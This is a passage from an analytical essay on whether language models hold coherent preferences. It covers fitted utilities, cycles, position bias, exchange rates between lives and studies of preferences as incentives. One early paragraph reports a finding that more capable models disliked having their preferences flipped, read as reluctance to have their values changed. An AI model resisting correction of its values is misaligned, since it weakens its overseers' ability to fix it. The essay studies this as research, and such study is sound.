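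The experiment also gave models no chance to resolve a conflict. Each question contained one pair of outcomes, so if a model chose a horse over a kayak, a kayak over a cloud storage account, and the storage account over a horse, the experiment never showed it those three answers together. The Cornell students, by contrast, had a chance to rank the plans that formed their cycles.

In another of the study's experiments, the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. More capable models tended to like a flip less when the two outcomes' fitted utilities were further apart. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are less willing to have their values changed, though they add that it does not show that present models resist such changes. An agent that wants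 to break a cycle in its preferences must accept that at least one of them will flip. But the questions did not describe the flip as a way of resolving a conflict, so the experiment does not show how a model would respond if it saw its own cycle.

### Retraining a model to agree with a citizen assembly

The study did follow one model, Meta's small open Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, through a change. The researchers wanted to replace its preferences with those of a citizen assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen to represent the public. For each question, they used a larger Llama model to simulate six citizens, whose age, occupation, income and other details came from United States census data. Each simulated citizen voted for one of two outcomes.

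The researchers then trained the small model to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If four of the six citizens preferred the first outcome, the model was trained to choose it 67 percent of the time. A second part of the training objective kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been before. After training on 10,196 questions, the model chose the outcome preferred by the assembly's majority on 90.6 percent of 2,550 other questions, compared with 73.2 percent before training.

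The researchers imposed this change from outside, rather than the model resolving its own inconsistencies. They chose the new preferences, and their training procedure adjusted the model wherever it differed from the assembly, whether or not the model's own preferences conflicted with each other.

A model that agrees more with the assembly is not necessarily more consistent, either. The majority votes of six citizens can form a cycle even if each citizen is consistent, just as a mixture of transitive rankings can within a single agent. A model that matched such an assembly perfectly would learn the cycle. In the experiment, different questions could also go to different citizens, which could create cycles too. The rise from 73.2 to 90.6 percent measures how closely the model matched the assembly, so it does not show that the model's preferences became more consistent.

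The researchers also repeated their test of open-ended questions on the retrained model. It gave the highest-utility answer 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6 percent before retraining. They describe this behaviour as mostly preserved.

### How many lives for one life

The paper's most widely discussed result concerned the value of human lives. The researchers asked models to compare outcomes in which various numbers of people from different countries were saved from terminal illness. After fitting a utility to each outcome, they fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

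U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people saved, and a and b are constants for that country. An exchange rate is the number of people from one country who must be saved to equal the utility of saving one person from another. If two countries have the same a, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the gap between their values of b. A gap of 2.3a gives a rate of 10 to 1. For GPT-4o, the researchers reported a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life.

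The rate grows exponentially with the gap, so modest changes in the fitted utilities have large effects on the rate. Increasing the gap by 0.7a doubles the rate, and increasing it from 2.3a to 4.6a raises the rate from 10 to 100.

In an early online comment on the paper, Olli Järviniemi called it a large leap from the method to the claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" lives at this rate. Someone who heard the claim without context might expect GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing almost ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a war, to weight Japanese lives ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or to tolerate ten times as many workplace deaths if it ran a company with American staff. Researchers could test these predictions in simulated situations that vary people's nationality. Järviniemi thought the paper provided very little evidence for any of them.

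Mazeika replied that the questions were about saving people who would otherwise die, not about liking one nationality more than another, and that the curves fitted the utilities very well. The researchers had left out cases where the fit was poor. This defends the curves well, but Järviniemi doubted whether the utilities would predict what the model does in other situations, and a close fit to the same answers cannot resolve that doubt. In reply to another critic, Mazeika argued that hypothetical preferences matter in their own right. If someone says they hate people from a certain country, most of us would worry even without proof that they would hurt anyone.

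Another critic reran part of the experiment and suspected that the models were reading the question differently from the researchers. GPT-4o-mini sometimes preferred receiving $30 to the rescue of a person from terminal illness. When asked why, it wrote about the money's tangible benefit to itself, and showed no sign of thinking that the person would die if it took the money. It seemed to be choosing between two pieces of news. (Mazeika tried the same question and found that the model almost always chose the rescue. The critic then got different results on different attempts.)

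News can be good or bad for reasons that have nothing to do with the value of a life. As the critic pointed out, news that doctors have saved someone in Nigeria from malaria is good. The same news about someone in the United States is more ambiguous, because malaria is so rare there that the case may point to an outbreak. A model could prefer the first piece of news while valuing both people equally.

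The critic therefore reworded the options to state what would happen to both groups. For example, one option might be that 600 Christians survive and 500 Muslims die, and the other that 500 Muslims survive and 600 Christians die. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, although the exchange rates were still not exactly one to one. The critic concluded that the fitted utilities were coherent within one wording, but that their sizes changed between wordings.

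Mazeika answered that the original questions were deliberately about the states of the world that the news implied, and that the reworded options described different states, so their utilities should differ. He agreed that the models do not have a single utility function, and added that when they reasoned before answering, the exchange rates moved much closer to one to one. In his view, the models still have utilities in a meaningful sense, but the value they place on an outcome depends on how much they can think first.

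This reply is reasonable, but it limits what we can conclude from the original ranking. GPT-4o has one set of utilities when it answers immediately and another when it reasons first. If we treat these as conflicting preferences, neither set shows how GPT-4o would resolve the conflict. To find out, someone would have to show it both sets of answers and see which it kept. Even then, a change of mind in one conversation would not be a lasting resolution unless it carried over to later ones.

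### Models that must do the task they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues responded to the complaint that such choices have no consequences by making each model carry out the task it had picked. They tested 20 models from ten companies. In one experiment, a model chose one of two questions and answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora. In another experiment, it chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, a collection that covers 44 occupations, and began work. The researchers stopped this work after a few hundred words to save money, but the models did not know that they would.

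The models had clear preferences. They tended to choose the shorter of two tasks more often when both were tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when both were creative. They liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products or making ethical judgments. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome. Most of their favourite questions were ones the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of essay models write when they can choose any topic.

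To measure coherence, the researchers counted the trios of options that formed a cycle. On the Quora questions, cycles became rarer as scores on a general index of capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. This result, which came from choices that committed the model to some work, agrees with the earlier finding.

Part of the correlation, however, comes from models choosing by position. Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured whichever option came first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second. If a model always takes the first option and the experimenter randomises the order, its pairwise choices among three tasks are like three coin tosses, and they form a cycle a quarter of the time. These cycles don't reflect conflicting views about the tasks, because the content of the tasks doesn't affect the model's choices.

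Wang and colleagues recalculated the correlations without models that had a strong position bias, meaning those that would pick the favoured position at least 76 percent of the time when the options were equally attractive.

| Choices | Models left | Correlation of cycles with capability | Probability of a correlation this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 14 | −0.60 | 2% |
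| Professional tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 42% |

The trend for Quora questions remained, but a second correlation measure, based only on the models' rank order, fell to −0.43, which could easily be due to chance. For professional tasks, there was little evidence of a trend left. The researchers suggest that a few weak models with strong biases and many cycles may have inflated the original result.

They nevertheless consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because a model that chooses in cycles is incoherent whether the cause is position bias or a real conflict in its preferences. That is sensible if we want to know whether someone could exploit the model's choices, but the cause matters a great deal if we want to know whether capable models have resolved conflicts among their preferences. A model that stops favouring the first option will produce fewer cycles, but it may rank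 the tasks just as before. Models that reason before they answer had much weaker position biases on average than those that do not. The researchers suggest this may be because they consider both options more fully.

Like the earlier study, this one compares models that different companies trained in different ways. It does not track any single model as its preferences change from cyclic to settled.

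### Fit as a measure of coherence

Mazeika and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper, from February 2025, that a good fit "indicates that the preferences are coherent". Later researchers have made fit a standard measure of coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), for instance, repeats the procedure with 5 percent of the pairs held out, and Autenrieth (2026) writes in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, "Model fit quality indicates preference coherence."

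Autenrieth asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. The fitted utilities predicted the majority answer for 92.79 percent of pairs, and only 22 of 10,000 randomly chosen trios formed a cycle. Autenrieth concluded that the model has a highly coherent value system.

The low cycle count is good evidence of consistent answers. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret, mainly because of the choice of scenarios. Each of 48 educational principles appeared in three versions, one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that violated it. About two-thirds of all pairs therefore compared different kinds of version. An agent that could only distinguish between good, neutral and bad teaching would answer most of these pairs consistently, even if it had no settled preferences within each group. The accuracy was also measured on the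 same pairs used for fitting, but this probably makes little difference with so many pairs and so few scenarios.

The utilities were wrong on 742 pairs, but GPT-5.1 split its answers evenly on 1,018 pairs, so some of the errors may be cases where it had no preference. An agent can be indifferent between two options without being incoherent, so the shortfall from 100 percent does not measure how many conflicts the model has yet to resolve.

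*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) fits a Thurstonian model to a language model's choices among 500 items and uses it to calculate a measure called decisiveness. Each pair of items gets a score of |2P − 1|, where P is the fitted probability that the language model prefers one item to the other. The score is 0 for an even split and 0.8 for a 90–10 split. Decisiveness is the average score over all pairs, reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

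The researchers use the decisiveness score to detect damage from training. When they trained the open model Qwen3-14B on invented documents to give it unusual behaviours, its score fell from 65.3 to 33.4. The score fell only to 44.5 when they instead trained an earlier version of the model, from before it had learned to act as an assistant, and added the resulting changes to the finished model. They call the loss a fall in preference coherence. Their choice of training method determined the size of the loss, so a difference in the score can come entirely from what developers do to a model.

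Decisiveness also fails to distinguish an agent with strong but conflicting preferences from one with no preferences. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses decisiveness to test preference consistency, with a version of the Thurstonian model that gives every option the same spread. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90 percent of the time. All three options win equally often, so the best fit gives them the same utility and predicts an even split for each pair. The agent's decisiveness is 0, the same as that of an agent that tosses a coin. To tell the two agents apart, an analyst has to check the recorded choices for the cycle.

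## Why a fit can improve without any repair

Suppose a ranking predicts 80 percent of a language model's choices in one study and 95 percent in a later one. The model may have resolved conflicts among its preferences, or its answers may just have become less noisy, or it may still have several conflicting rankings but now act on one of them more often. The figure could also rise with no change in the model if the analyst asked easier questions, pooled the answers differently or used a test that almost any agent would pass.

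### Less noise

Suppose that, in a Thurstonian model, A's mean utility is one unit above B's and both utilities have a standard deviation of 2. The agent picks A over B with probability Φ(1/√(2² + 2²)) = Φ(0.35), about 64 percent. If both standard deviations shrink to 0.5, the probability becomes Φ(1/√(0.5² + 0.5²)) = Φ(1.41), about 92 percent. The means have not changed, so on average the agent values A and B as it did before.

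Less noise also makes cycles rarer, as it did for the person who chose more carefully the second time. If we add an option C one unit below B and ask about each of the three pairs once, the answers form a cycle about 20 percent of the time when the spreads are 2 and less than 1 percent of the time when they are 0.5.

Anyone running a language model can control some of this noise. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each word or symbol it could produce next. A setting called temperature determines how often it produces one with a lower score. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this procedure is exactly a random utility model, in which the logits are the fixed utilities and the temperature sets the size of the random term. If the logit for "A" is one unit above the logit for "B", a model choosing between them picks "A"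 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 98 percent of the time at temperature 0.25. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted means hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99.

Lowering the noise does not remove a real cycle. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of every choice. If a language model chose each option in a three-way cycle over the next 60, 90 and 65 percent of the time, halving the temperature would raise those shares to 69, 99 and 78 percent, making the cycle more pronounced.

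### More easy questions

Suppose an agent chooses in circles among ten of the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, and is perfectly consistent otherwise. The ten outcomes form only 45 pairs with each other. If the fitted utilities predict half of those pairs correctly and every other pair perfectly, their overall accuracy depends mainly on how many other outcomes the analyst includes:

| Outcomes in the study | Pairs | Share of pairs among the ten | Accuracy |
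|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 23.7% | 88.2% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.9% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.04% | 99.98% |

The agent is equally inconsistent in every row. An analyst who extended the list from 20 outcomes to 500 would report a much better fit and would probably never notice the problem. A random sample of 1,000 held-out pairs has about a 70 percent chance of including none of the 45 pairs among the ten options. Counting cycles would not help much, because the ten options can form at most 40 cyclic trios, and the whole list contains 20.7 million trios.

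Mazeika and colleagues favored close comparisons when fitting utilities. This would offer some protection, because each outcome in a cycle is preferred to some of the others but not to all of them, so their utilities are often similar. But they measured accuracy on random pairs. To find a small group of conflicting preferences, an analyst would have to ask the agent about every pair within small groups of outcomes and report the results for each group separately.

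### Answers pooled over both orders

Imagine a language model that always answers "A". An analyst asks it to choose between a kayak and a horse, a horse and a car, and a car and a kayak, labeling the first option in each pair "A". The model therefore picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over the car, and the car over the kayak. No ranking can match more than two of these three choices.

Now the analyst asks each question in both orders and pools the answers, which is called order averaging. Each option wins exactly half the time, and a utility function that gives all three options the same utility predicts these shares perfectly. Pooling has removed the cycle from the data, but the language model still answers "A" to every question.

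In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues compare fits with and without order averaging. Across many language models, the averaged fits predicted held-out choices much better. They conclude that a language model that picks the same letter in both orders is expressing indifference, much as a person forced to choose between two equally good options might always take the first.

The paper's main example is a choice between $3,000 and a car, where GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 on offer, it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. When the models had no strong preference between two options, GPT-4o tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

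The example shows that GPT-4o takes account of the options as well as the letters. It is weaker evidence of indifference, because a habit could produce the same answers. Suppose a language model's habit in effect adds a fixed bonus to the utility of whichever option comes first. The bonus would decide close comparisons but make no difference when one option was far better, as happened with the car. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option could change the value a language model attached to it, but that this affected choices only when the model was close to indifferent. Indifference and habit would both predict that result too.

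The improvement in fit does not settle the matter either, since order averaging cancels a fixed bonus whether or not the language model is indifferent. It can also hide a real preference. Take an agent that follows a Bradley–Terry model, with a utility gap of 1 between two options. Here is how often it picks the better one if the first option also gets a bonus:

| Bonus for the first option | Better option first | Better option second | Average |
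|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% |

In the last row, an analyst with 20 answers would almost certainly see an even split and conclude that the agent was indifferent. Wang and colleagues avoid this assumption by estimating the position bias as a separate term in their Bradley–Terry fit and removing it from the scores. In principle, this can recover the gap of 1 in every row, although the gap is hard to estimate when a very strong bias leaves little variation in the answers.

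Smaller changes to the sum of money would help distinguish indifference from habit. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $4,000 and the car. If it were indifferent between the car and each sum, and its preferences were transitive, it would also be indifferent between $3,000 and $4,000. If it instead chose $4,000 over $3,000 in both orders, a habit of answering "A" would be the better explanation for its answers about the car, or perhaps an inability to compare cars with money.

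Another approach is to let language models say that they have no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. The models could choose one value or give a neutral answer, either "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent across models. Forced choices therefore often hide the lack of a firm preference, though "Depends" is not the same as indifference. A model might clearly prefer truthfulness in some situations and privacy in others.

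Adding a neutral option does not always have such a large effect. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added the answer "Prefer not to answer". Language models used it, but it rarely changed their measured preferences by more than 5 percentage points. The most direct test of the indifference explanation would be to find pairs on which a language model sticks to one letter, offer it a neutral answer, and check whether it chooses that answer more often on those pairs than on others.

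Mahajan and colleagues also show that handling neutral answers differently can greatly change a measure of consistency, even when the language models stay the same. They compared each model's ranking of the 16 values with a second ranking, based on its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation between the two rankings for LLaMA-3.1-405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they did the same for the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

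### Several rankings in one agent

Suppose an agent acts on the ranking A, B, C 60 percent of the time, on B, C, A 20 percent of the time and on C, A, B 20 percent of the time. It picks A over B under the first and third rankings, so 80 percent of the time. It also picks B over C 80 percent of the time, and A over C 60 percent of the time. The ranking A, B, C matches all three majority choices, so an analyst who tests the ranking only against majority choices will report perfect accuracy, even though the agent acts on a different ranking 40 percent of the time.

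An agent like this can stop choosing in a cycle while keeping all its conflicting rankings. If it acted on each ranking a third of the time, its majority choices would form a cycle. The cycle disappears once it acts on the ranking A, B, C more than half the time. The other two rankings still influence its choices, but less often.

The exact shares reveal the mixture. If the choices came from a single ranking with independent, equally sized noise, they would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if the agent picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, its share of choices for A over C must be at least as large as the larger of those two shares. Here the agent should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time, but it does so only 60 percent of the time.

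Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used this condition to look for mixtures in seven open-weight language models. They gave each one four tasks, with 50 items per task:

- choosing the funnier of two jokes
- choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit, based on the Moral Machine experiment
- choosing the more populous of two American cities
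- choosing the isotope with the longer half-life

The language models compared every pair of items several times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. Random letters served as labels, so that a preference for "A" could not affect the results.

For each language model and task, the researchers measured how far trios of items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity on average. They then measured the same shortfall in 1,000 sets of choices simulated from a single ranking with noise. The real shortfall was larger than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when they analysed each order and each version of the instructions separately. In one trio, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

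Next, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own utilities. In this model, the agent draws one set of utilities at random before each choice. It then either chooses according to that set or, with some probability, tosses a coin. The following table gives the effective number of rankings in each fit, which is 1 if a single ranking accounts for all the choices and 3 if three rankings each account for a third of them. For the agent with the 60, 20 and 20 percent mixture, it would be about 2.6.

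| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

(An asterisk marks a fit in which the estimation did not converge well.)

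More rankings can always fit the same data more closely, so the researchers also tested the mixtures on new pairs. They divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group using models fitted to the other four. They compared the mixture with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and with one that allowed for coin tosses. In most cases the mixture predicted the held-out shares at least as well as both other models. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The researchers plot the gains for each case but do not give an average.

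This is good evidence that a single Bradley–Terry ranking leaves out something systematic, but it is less clear that the missing part is a set of competing rankings. Gemma 3 12B violated strong stochastic transitivity on jokes, cities and half-lives, yet the mixture model found only one ranking for each, so something else must have caused those violations. OLMo 3 7B's fit for city populations used almost five rankings, even though the extra rankings hardly improved prediction.

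Unequal noise is one possible cause. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this holds only if the noise is the same for every option. In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, each option has its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The agent picks A over B 92 percent of the time and B over C 63 percent of the time, but A over C only 74 percent of the time. This violates the condition even though the agent has a single ranking and the noise is independent. Independent bell curves could not, however, produce a majority cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's. Chawla and colleagues did not compare their mixture with such a model. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items, and that no evidence beyond the choices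 yet confirms the rankings they inferred.

A model can also have several rankings without having several sets of values. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th largest American city. The researchers describe this as confusion about particular items, but attribute the multiple rankings in moral dilemmas to competing values. They suggest that language models acquire competing values from the many people who wrote their training text and rated their answers.

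The two Gemma models show why having fewer rankings is not evidence of repair. On moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.9 for Gemma 3 12B and 1.0 for the newer Gemma 4 31B. If the newer model had inherited the older one's conflict and resolved it, we would expect the two to agree on many dilemmas. But the correlation between their overall rankings was only 0.06. Gemma 4 31B consistently protects children and pregnant women, a pattern that neither of the older model's main rankings clearly matches.

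### Tests that random choices would pass

Some sets of questions give an agent little opportunity to be inconsistent. Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on two goods on each of two visits. On the first visit one good costs $1 a unit and the other $2, and on the second the prices are swapped. The purchases contradict each other only if each basket would have cost less than $12 on the other visit, which means the shopper spent less than a third of the money on the cheaper good both times. Someone who divided the money at random would do that one time in nine, and so would look consistent 89 percent of the time. If the budget had doubled between visits and prices had stayed the same, no two purchases that used the whole budget could have been inconsistent.

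In 1962, Gary Becker described consumers who choose at random within their budgets. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), Bronars built on this in 1987 by calculating how often a consistency test would detect such consumers. The analyst simulates many random choosers, gives them the same questions as the real subjects, and counts how many fail the test. The share that fails is the test's power, which is 11 percent in the shopping example.

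An agent that tosses a coin to choose between each pair of options will reveal a cycle 25 percent of the time with three options, 63 percent with four and 88 percent with five, if the analyst asks about every pair. But if the analyst has ten options and compares each one only with the next on the list, the nine answers cannot form a cycle.

Combining tests can make them much harder to pass by chance. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) calculates that random choices would pass one of its consistency tests 42.7 percent of the time. They would pass each of four other tests between 6 and 9 percent of the time, but a test that combines the same decisions only 0.05 percent of the time, or 1.4 percent if the subject is allowed two errors.

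In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers failed the consistency test, so an easy set of budgets cannot explain GPT's high scores. The study also reports predictive success, the share of real subjects who pass minus the share of random choosers who would pass. If 95 percent of subjects passed, predictive success would be about 95 points on this test but only 6 points on the test with the two shopping trips.

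Bronars's test is limited because choosing at random is an extreme form of inconsistency. A consistency test could catch almost every random chooser and still miss an agent whose choices form a cycle among ten of 500 outcomes. An analyst who wants to know whether a test would detect that kind of conflict should simulate agents that have it and count how many fail the test.

### When a better fit is evidence of repair

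A good fit on a demanding test does rule some things out. For instance, the 92 percent accuracy of GPT-4o's fitted utilities rules out random answering and limits how widespread GPT-4o's conflicts can be. If the fitted ranking goes against the majority choice in 8 percent of all pairs, or about 10,000 pairs, every majority cycle must include at least one of those pairs.

To show that an agent has resolved a conflict, an analyst would have to start with a known conflict in the agent's preferences and ask that agent the same questions before and after the supposed repair. For a language model, this means using the same version and the same wording. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results of consistency tests on language models vary with the prompt, the version and the subject of the questions.

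Suppose the agent with the 60, 90 and 65 percent shares sees its cycle and afterwards picks A over B only 20 percent of the time, while its other two shares stay the same. Its majority choices now fit the ranking B, C, A. Less noise cannot explain this, because it would have pushed the share for A over B up towards 69 percent. Easier questions or a weaker test cannot explain it either, because the questions have not changed. The analyst should still check that the new preference holds in each order separately, and that the agent has not just begun to act on one of several rankings more often. Asking about all three pairs together on many occasions would help, because an agent that switches between rankings would give consistent answers on each occasion but follow different rankings on different occasions.

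Even a lasting change in exactly the right preference could come from outside the agent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) turns Afriat's index into a penalty on a language model's inconsistent choices during training. If the training works, the model will answer the same questions more consistently, and particular conflicts may disappear permanently. But the developers will have removed them, so an analyst would have to rule out retraining as well as compare the agent with similar ones that were never shown their conflicts.

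## Whether fitted utilities predict new choices, effort and internal activity

If a fitted utility function describes what an agent values, it should help predict more than the agent's answers to another batch of the same questions. The agent's choices should shift in the expected direction when we improve or worsen an option. It may also work harder for outcomes near the top of its ranking, and some of its internal activity may track the fitted utilities and affect its choices. Researchers have looked for all of these effects in language models, with mixed results.

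### Better and worse versions of one option

Suppose a language model prefers A to B. If it also prefers an improved version of A to A, but prefers B to the improved version, its preferences form a cycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) searched for conflicts of this kind in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, giving seven versions ordered from worst to best.

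The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show a ladder about a person who is happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt. Human checkers revised the unclear ladders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then tested whether the steps were in a sensible order, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, such as one saying that an alligator is saved from death. It answered each question 20 times, ten in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls as the steps get better. Ajayi and colleagues checked 3,000 curves for each of 16 set-ups, counting a model twice if they ran it with reasoning both on and off.

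| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Direct choices between two steps that favoured the better one | 97.3% |
| Fit of the closest curve with no reversals (1 is perfect) | 0.932 |
| Curves with a statistically reliable trend | 77.2% |
| Curves that never fall | 59.5% |

When the models saw two steps side by side, they nearly always picked the better one, yet about two in five curves fell at some point. For instance, GLM-4.5-Hybrid was less likely to choose ordinary happiness over the alligator than mild happiness over the alligator. Its curve fell again between the sixth step and the top.

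A simple formula still predicted the choices well, even though its curves cannot reverse direction and the models' curves often do. Ajayi and colleagues fitted it to 80 percent of the comparisons, letting each step up a ladder change the log-odds by the same amount and giving each fixed statement its own difficulty. They tested it on the remaining comparisons by measuring how often it gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the ladder than to one that did not. The average was 91.8 percent, against 66.4 percent when they shuffled the steps.

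### Small dips and flat curves

The strict test treats small and large dips alike. In an example from Ajayi and colleagues, a fall from 50 to 48 percent is enough to fail a curve. With 20 random answers per question, chance alone would fail many curves. If two neighbouring steps both had a true win rate of 50 percent, the second would appear lower about 44 percent of the time. However, Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a model should give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same question. Random error is therefore a less plausible explanation for failed curves than it would be at a higher temperature.

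A dip in the win rate is a preference cycle only if it crosses 50 percent, so that the model usually picks the lower step over the alligator but the alligator over the higher step. If the rate falls from 95 to 85 percent, the model still usually prefers both steps to the alligator, and its majority choices are consistent. The 40.5 percent of curves that fail therefore include milder inconsistencies as well as cycles. Counting only the dips that cross 50 percent would measure cycles more directly.

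The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model always answered "A", each option would win half of the comparisons at every step once the analyst pooled the two orders, and the model would score 100 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 percent with reasoning on, but it also had the smallest share of curves with a reliable trend, 58.0 percent. A flat curve can still reflect perfectly consistent preferences, such as those of someone who would save the alligator whatever the human felt.

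A version of GLM-4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant had the lowest score, 10.1 percent. For this model, the researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly instead of counting 20 replies. Exact ties are rare among such probabilities, so a curve could fail because it dropped by a fraction of a point, when it would have counted as flat for another model. Without this model, the average score rises from 59.5 to 62.8 percent.

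These problems make it hard to compare models. Ajayi and colleagues found that consistency did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1 percent without reasoning and the full GPT-5.4 only 41.3 percent, while the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0 percent. This is some evidence against the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported, but a test that rewarded flat curves less might rank the models differently.

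### What reasoning changes

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 Nano's answers more consistent, more likely by leading it to weigh the same considerations in every question than by leading it to repair conflicts between answers. With reasoning on or off, the model was shown one pair of options at a time, so it could not have changed an answer because it conflicted with another. The improvement does look more like repair than a difference between a small model and a large one does, because the same model became more consistent.

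The change also lasts only while reasoning is switched on, because reasoning does not alter the model's parameters. A user who switches reasoning off should get the old pattern of answers back. At most, the model avoids a conflict in its current answer.

Some of the gain may come from flatter curves. The share of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves with a reliable trend fell from 86.1 to 76.8 percent when reasoning was on. Flatter curves probably don't explain the whole gain, since the simple formula also predicted the model's held-out choices better.

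Reasoning helped least with the subjects on which GPT-5.4 was least consistent. The share of curves that never fell rose from 56 to 90 percent on ladders about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 percent on those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training text contains more real disagreement about religion. If so, thinking longer about a religious comparison may raise more considerations without settling how to rank them.

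### Preferred outcomes as rewards

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether language models work harder for something they want, as people often do. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four domains: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people of various nationalities, saving the lives of animals, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average.

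A forum post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, describes most of the preferences as sensible. The models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and elephants to cockroaches. But they rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe, which would be alarming if it affected how models treat people.

The researchers then gave each model pairs of prompts asking for essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, or translations from Chinese into English. Both prompts in a pair described the same task as part of a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's work won. One prompt's outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other's from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

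The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse on these tasks and that the judges could tell the difference.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome from the top third | Outcome from the bottom third | 51.2% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
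| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so it is compatible with no effect or a small one. An instruction to try hard clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome clearly improved it in none.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Larger gaps between the two fitted utilities did not produce larger differences in quality. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than a prompt that promised nothing. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. The models had room to improve, because the instruction to try hard easily beat the ordinary prompts, while prompts with preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary ones. That instruction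 also lengthened the failure reports by about 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two.

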